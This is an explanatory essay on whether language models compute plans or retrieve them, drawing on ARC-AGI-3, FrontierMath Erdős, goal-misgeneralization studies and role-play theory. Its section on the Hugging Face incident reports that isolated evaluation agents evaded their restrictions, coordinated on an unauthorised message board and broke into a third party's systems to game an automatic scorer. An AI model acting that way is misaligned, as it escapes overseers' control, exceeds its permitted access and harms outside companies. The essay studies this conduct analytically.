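The foundation took the first approach with ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games that its own studio made by hand. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the keys do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned with new rules or objects. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and their designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing video games.

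The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. This standard is lenient. If each game has a 1,000-line solution and the two solutions share 800 lines, a program for both needs 1,200 lines. That is only 40 per cent fewer than 2,000, so the games pass. The check removes near-duplicates, but a player could still reuse much of one game's solution in another.

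Luck is a less likely explanation for success. The designers ran random players for up to a million steps to make sure that random play couldn't get past any level after the first. The scoring also discourages trial and error by comparing the player's number of actions with that of first-time human players. According to *VISTA* (2026), which tests an AI system on the 25 public games, finishing a level in as many actions as the human baseline earns full credit, taking more earns less, and an unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels count for more. A score of 60 per cent therefore doesn't mean that a player finished 60 per cent of the games.

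People can solve every game. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recorded attempts by two models that had also scored below 1 per cent. The models repeatedly mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, then wasted actions on moves that would have made sense in those games. The proposed criterion predicts very similar behaviour from a system that retrieves its plans.

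Other failures look more like the result of an inadequate world model. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but never worked out that it should turn the container before pouring. In another, it finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. A tester who saw only that level would have credited the model with understanding the game, but the second level required pushing and matching shapes, and the model never recovered.

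### One model, two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Like the earlier scores, this came from the semi-private set of games. The foundation doesn't publish these games, but commercial models run on their makers' computers, which receive each game during testing.

On the same day, ARC Prize published a score of 99.9 per cent for the same model. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model, returns its moves and determines what earlier information it can use. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations.

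| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent is the fair measure of progress, because both scores come from the Standard harness. News reports often compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the difference reflects both an improvement in the model and a change in how much it could remember.

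OpenAI had already complained that the Standard harness made its models look worse than they were. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level, while Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. Some of the early failures may therefore have come from models losing their earlier reasoning rather than from an inability to plan in unfamiliar games.

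Critics quoted in the press attribute the higher score to the software around the model. That objection is much stronger when the software contains advice about the game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a known game with a hand-built harness, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game. The people who built the harness had done much of the planning in advance, as Blockhead's programmers did. The Provider Adapter preserves what Astra itself has worked out, so Astra's 99.9 per cent is reasonable evidence of what the model can do in these games when it has a good memory.

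Astra's play also suggests that it computed its plans. Its notes recorded where objects were, what each control did and which changes to make in what order. On the Standard harness, the model loses its hidden reasoning between requests and has to rely on such notes, which makes them better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. In a separate setup that let it run code, Astra wrote its own planning programs. For a maze with guards, it built a world model and searched it. It started with a route-finding program, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

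With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. A player that was still guessing would need more actions. Nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that Astra had practised on many similar games. The public games had been available for months, and a developer could have generated more like them. Such practice could teach a model the useful general skill of exploring a game with unknown rules, but it would also make the format of the test familiar.

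### Problems that nobody had solved

An unsolved mathematical problem avoids some of this uncertainty, because no training text can contain its solution. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test that the research organisation Epoch AI and the mathematician Thomas Bloom built from such problems. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the problems of the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. The model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

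A Lean proof is quite like a plan. It starts from accepted facts, each step is allowed only under certain conditions, and the goal is to prove the conjecture or its negation.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, which each had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five, at a cost of over $220,000.

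One of those five is about sets of whole numbers, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which every selection adds up to a different total. Erdős conjectured that in such a set of *n* numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes. Mathematicians had been trying to settle the question since 1931, so Astra can't have copied the proof from earlier work.

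Astra disproved a conjecture about networks in all six of its attempts, and after a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think it used three different arguments. This variety suggests that Astra wasn't retrieving a stored solution, because a system that had stored one would be more likely to repeat it.

These results rule out a stored proof, but Astra may still have used stored techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum that runs from reproducing a published solution to recombining known results in ways that count as real research. Even a famous problem may need only a small, overlooked change to an existing method. Experts can take a long time to tell which ideas are new, but that judgement isn't needed to distinguish a retrieved plan from a computed one. If Astra had no stored answer and worked out how to combine known techniques into a valid proof, it computed the proof.

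The 66 failures in the official run are weak evidence about retrieval, because people had also failed to solve these problems. Some models may also have found an argument but been unable to write it in Lean. For one earlier Erdős problem, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean.

The test will lose its main advantage as solutions appear. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Epoch plans to exclude any problem solved before a model's training data ends. Even so, the test covers only new instances of a familiar kind of task, since models train on a great deal of mathematics.

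### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, on agents that were supposed to work alone and without the internet. Some of the agents got around these restrictions, found ways to communicate, and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did this in a setting that nobody had designed as a test of planning.

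In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report an investigation for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them later joined the attack. The agents divided up the work and assigned it to one another. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass their work.

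The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They could already work out the answers they had to submit, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the whole effort did not improve their scores. The agents had based an elaborate plan on a false belief about their environment, much as Opus 4.7 did in the game where it thought a click would teleport its character.

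The agents can't have had a stored plan for the whole operation, because it depended on the details of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, including security flaws that nobody had reported. The closest the incident came to a changed task was probably in early July, when OpenAI rebuilt one of the affected systems and incidentally wiped an earlier message board. Agents soon set up another by a different method.

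But the agents had practised parts of it. According to OpenAI, agents had been leaving one another unauthorised messages during training since May. It believes this behaviour grew out of exercises in which agents were allowed to cooperate. A training run that contributed to the main model also reinforced attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems, and these attempts became more common during the run. Individual steps in the attack resembled techniques that security researchers have written about for years. Most likely, the agents combined familiar kinds of step into a sequence that fitted an unfamiliar situation. On the definitions used here, that sequence was computed, even if every kind of step in it was familiar.

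It is much harder to tell how far ahead any single agent had planned, because hundreds of agents working side by side, with immediate feedback on what worked, can make a lot of progress by trial and error. A controlled test would restart the same agents in a sealed copy of the systems, change one thing at a time, and see whether they anticipated the change, but nobody can do that with the original incident.

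Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 agent transcripts. The transcripts were so numerous and long that the team relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them, and these agents often made mistakes. The analysis covered only agents that had used the message board, a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the investigation did not cover the earlier events in training. The incident shows that models can sustain a complicated effort in a setting their developers never prepared, but it does not show how often they would succeed.

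### Skilful pursuit of the wrong goal

The agents in July were competent, but they weren't doing what OpenAI had asked. Researchers had studied this combination in much simpler systems. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before.

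The agent failed the changed task if the goal is to get the coin, but succeeded if the goal is to reach the end of the level. The proposed criterion is whether the system's plan works in the new case, which depends on the goal the tester has in mind. A tester who judges the agent only by the intended goal could mistake a competent agent for one that repeats old plans.

CoinRun doesn't show that the agent planned, because a compiled procedure such as "keep going right and jump over whatever is in the way" would produce the same behaviour. The experiment shows only that skill can carry over to a new situation when the intended goal doesn't. Putting the coin in random places in even a small share of training levels made the agent much more likely to go to it.

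In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in DeepMind's language model Gopher. They gave it examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before working out a sum. When they then gave it a sum with no unknowns, it sometimes asked a question anyway, such as "What's 6?". It seemed to have learned to ask a question first, whether or not it needed more information.

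Looking inside an agent can help to identify its goal. Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always near the top right-hand corner of a maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network that controlled such a mouse. They found parts of the network that tracked the cheese, and could draw the mouse towards other squares by changing the activity in those parts. When the cheese was elsewhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, so it may not have had a single goal that a tester could identify from one run.

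### Plans that belong to a character

A language model's plan may serve the goal of a character rather than a goal of its own. For example, a tester could ask a model to write a thief's plan for robbing a museum, then change where the alarm is. If the plan changes to suit the alarm's new location, that is evidence that the model computed it, but the goal may still be only the thief's. The same model will plan to catch the thief if the tester asks it to play the guard.

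The pseudonymous writer janus developed this distinction in *Simulators* (2022), an essay about models trained to predict text. The essay distinguishes the model, which works out how a text would continue, from the characters that appear in the text. A model trained only to predict can produce characters with almost any goal, and some of them may plan much better than others.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) make a related argument in *Role play with large language models*, using a game of twenty questions. The model claims to have thought of an object, and when the player gives up, it names one that fits all its answers. If the player asks it to generate that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits just as well. The model had never settled on an object, even though the character it was playing claimed to have one in mind. Similarly, a character may announce a long-term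 plan that the model hasn't worked out.

The criterion can therefore help show whether planning occurs, but not whose goal the plan serves. To find out, a tester has to keep the situation the same and change the character. If the goal disappears with the character, it probably came from the role, but if it persists across many roles, it more likely came from the model's training. The July agents gave themselves various names and had different tasks, yet many of them looked for ways to cheat the scorer, which fits better with a goal that came from training.

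A character's plans can still cause harm. Shanahan and colleagues point out that someone who loses money to a deceitful chatbot gains little from knowing that it was only playing a part. The same is true of a company whose servers an agent has broken into.

### How far novelty still limits models

In June 2024, the researcher Egg Syntax argued in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* that forecasts of rapid progress depended on whether language models could reason about problems unlike those in their training. Models at the time did badly on renamed planning tasks and the original ARC puzzles, which suggested that they might not be able to. If neither larger models nor additional software could overcome this limitation, extrapolating from past improvements would make human-level AI seem closer than it was.

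Five months later, Egg Syntax changed position in *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*, mainly because OpenAI's o1-preview had done much better on such tasks. In early 2025, *Numberwang*, a small follow-up with Nicky Case, asked models to discover hidden rules about lists of numbers by proposing and testing hypotheses. Most did badly, though the best showed some promise. These updates were reasonable at the time. ARC-AGI-3 has since tested the same ability on a much larger scale, and Astra discovered unstated rules more efficiently than most people.

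The foundation behind that test was still sceptical in April 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* argued that reasoning models can automate a field only if they have enough knowledge of it and can check their answers exactly during training, whereas people can reason about fields they know little about. On this view, models have learned chains of reasoning for particular kinds of task rather than a general ability to reason. That fits the models that kept mistaking other games for Breakout and Tetris better than it fits Astra. In September, ARC Prize wrote that Astra had met the bar for building causal world models and achieving goals without specific instructions.

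Sceptics can still fairly object that the games in ARC-AGI-3 are deterministic and have definite endings, and proofs in Lean are either valid or not, so both tests favour tasks on which a model could have trained with exact feedback. They can also object that such closed puzzles don't capture the open-endedness of the real world, a point ARC Prize's organisers make themselves, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The Hugging Face incident took place in a messier setting, but it can't serve as the missing test because nobody controlled the conditions.

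There is now strong evidence that language models can pursue goals without having stored something close to a complete plan. Researchers still disagree about how much models' skill at handling novelty depends on practice with similar kinds of novelty. One test would be to give a finished model games in a format that has no public examples and gives no clear signal of success. If its skill depends on practice, it should do much worse on these games than on ARC-AGI-3, even when people find the two equally easy.
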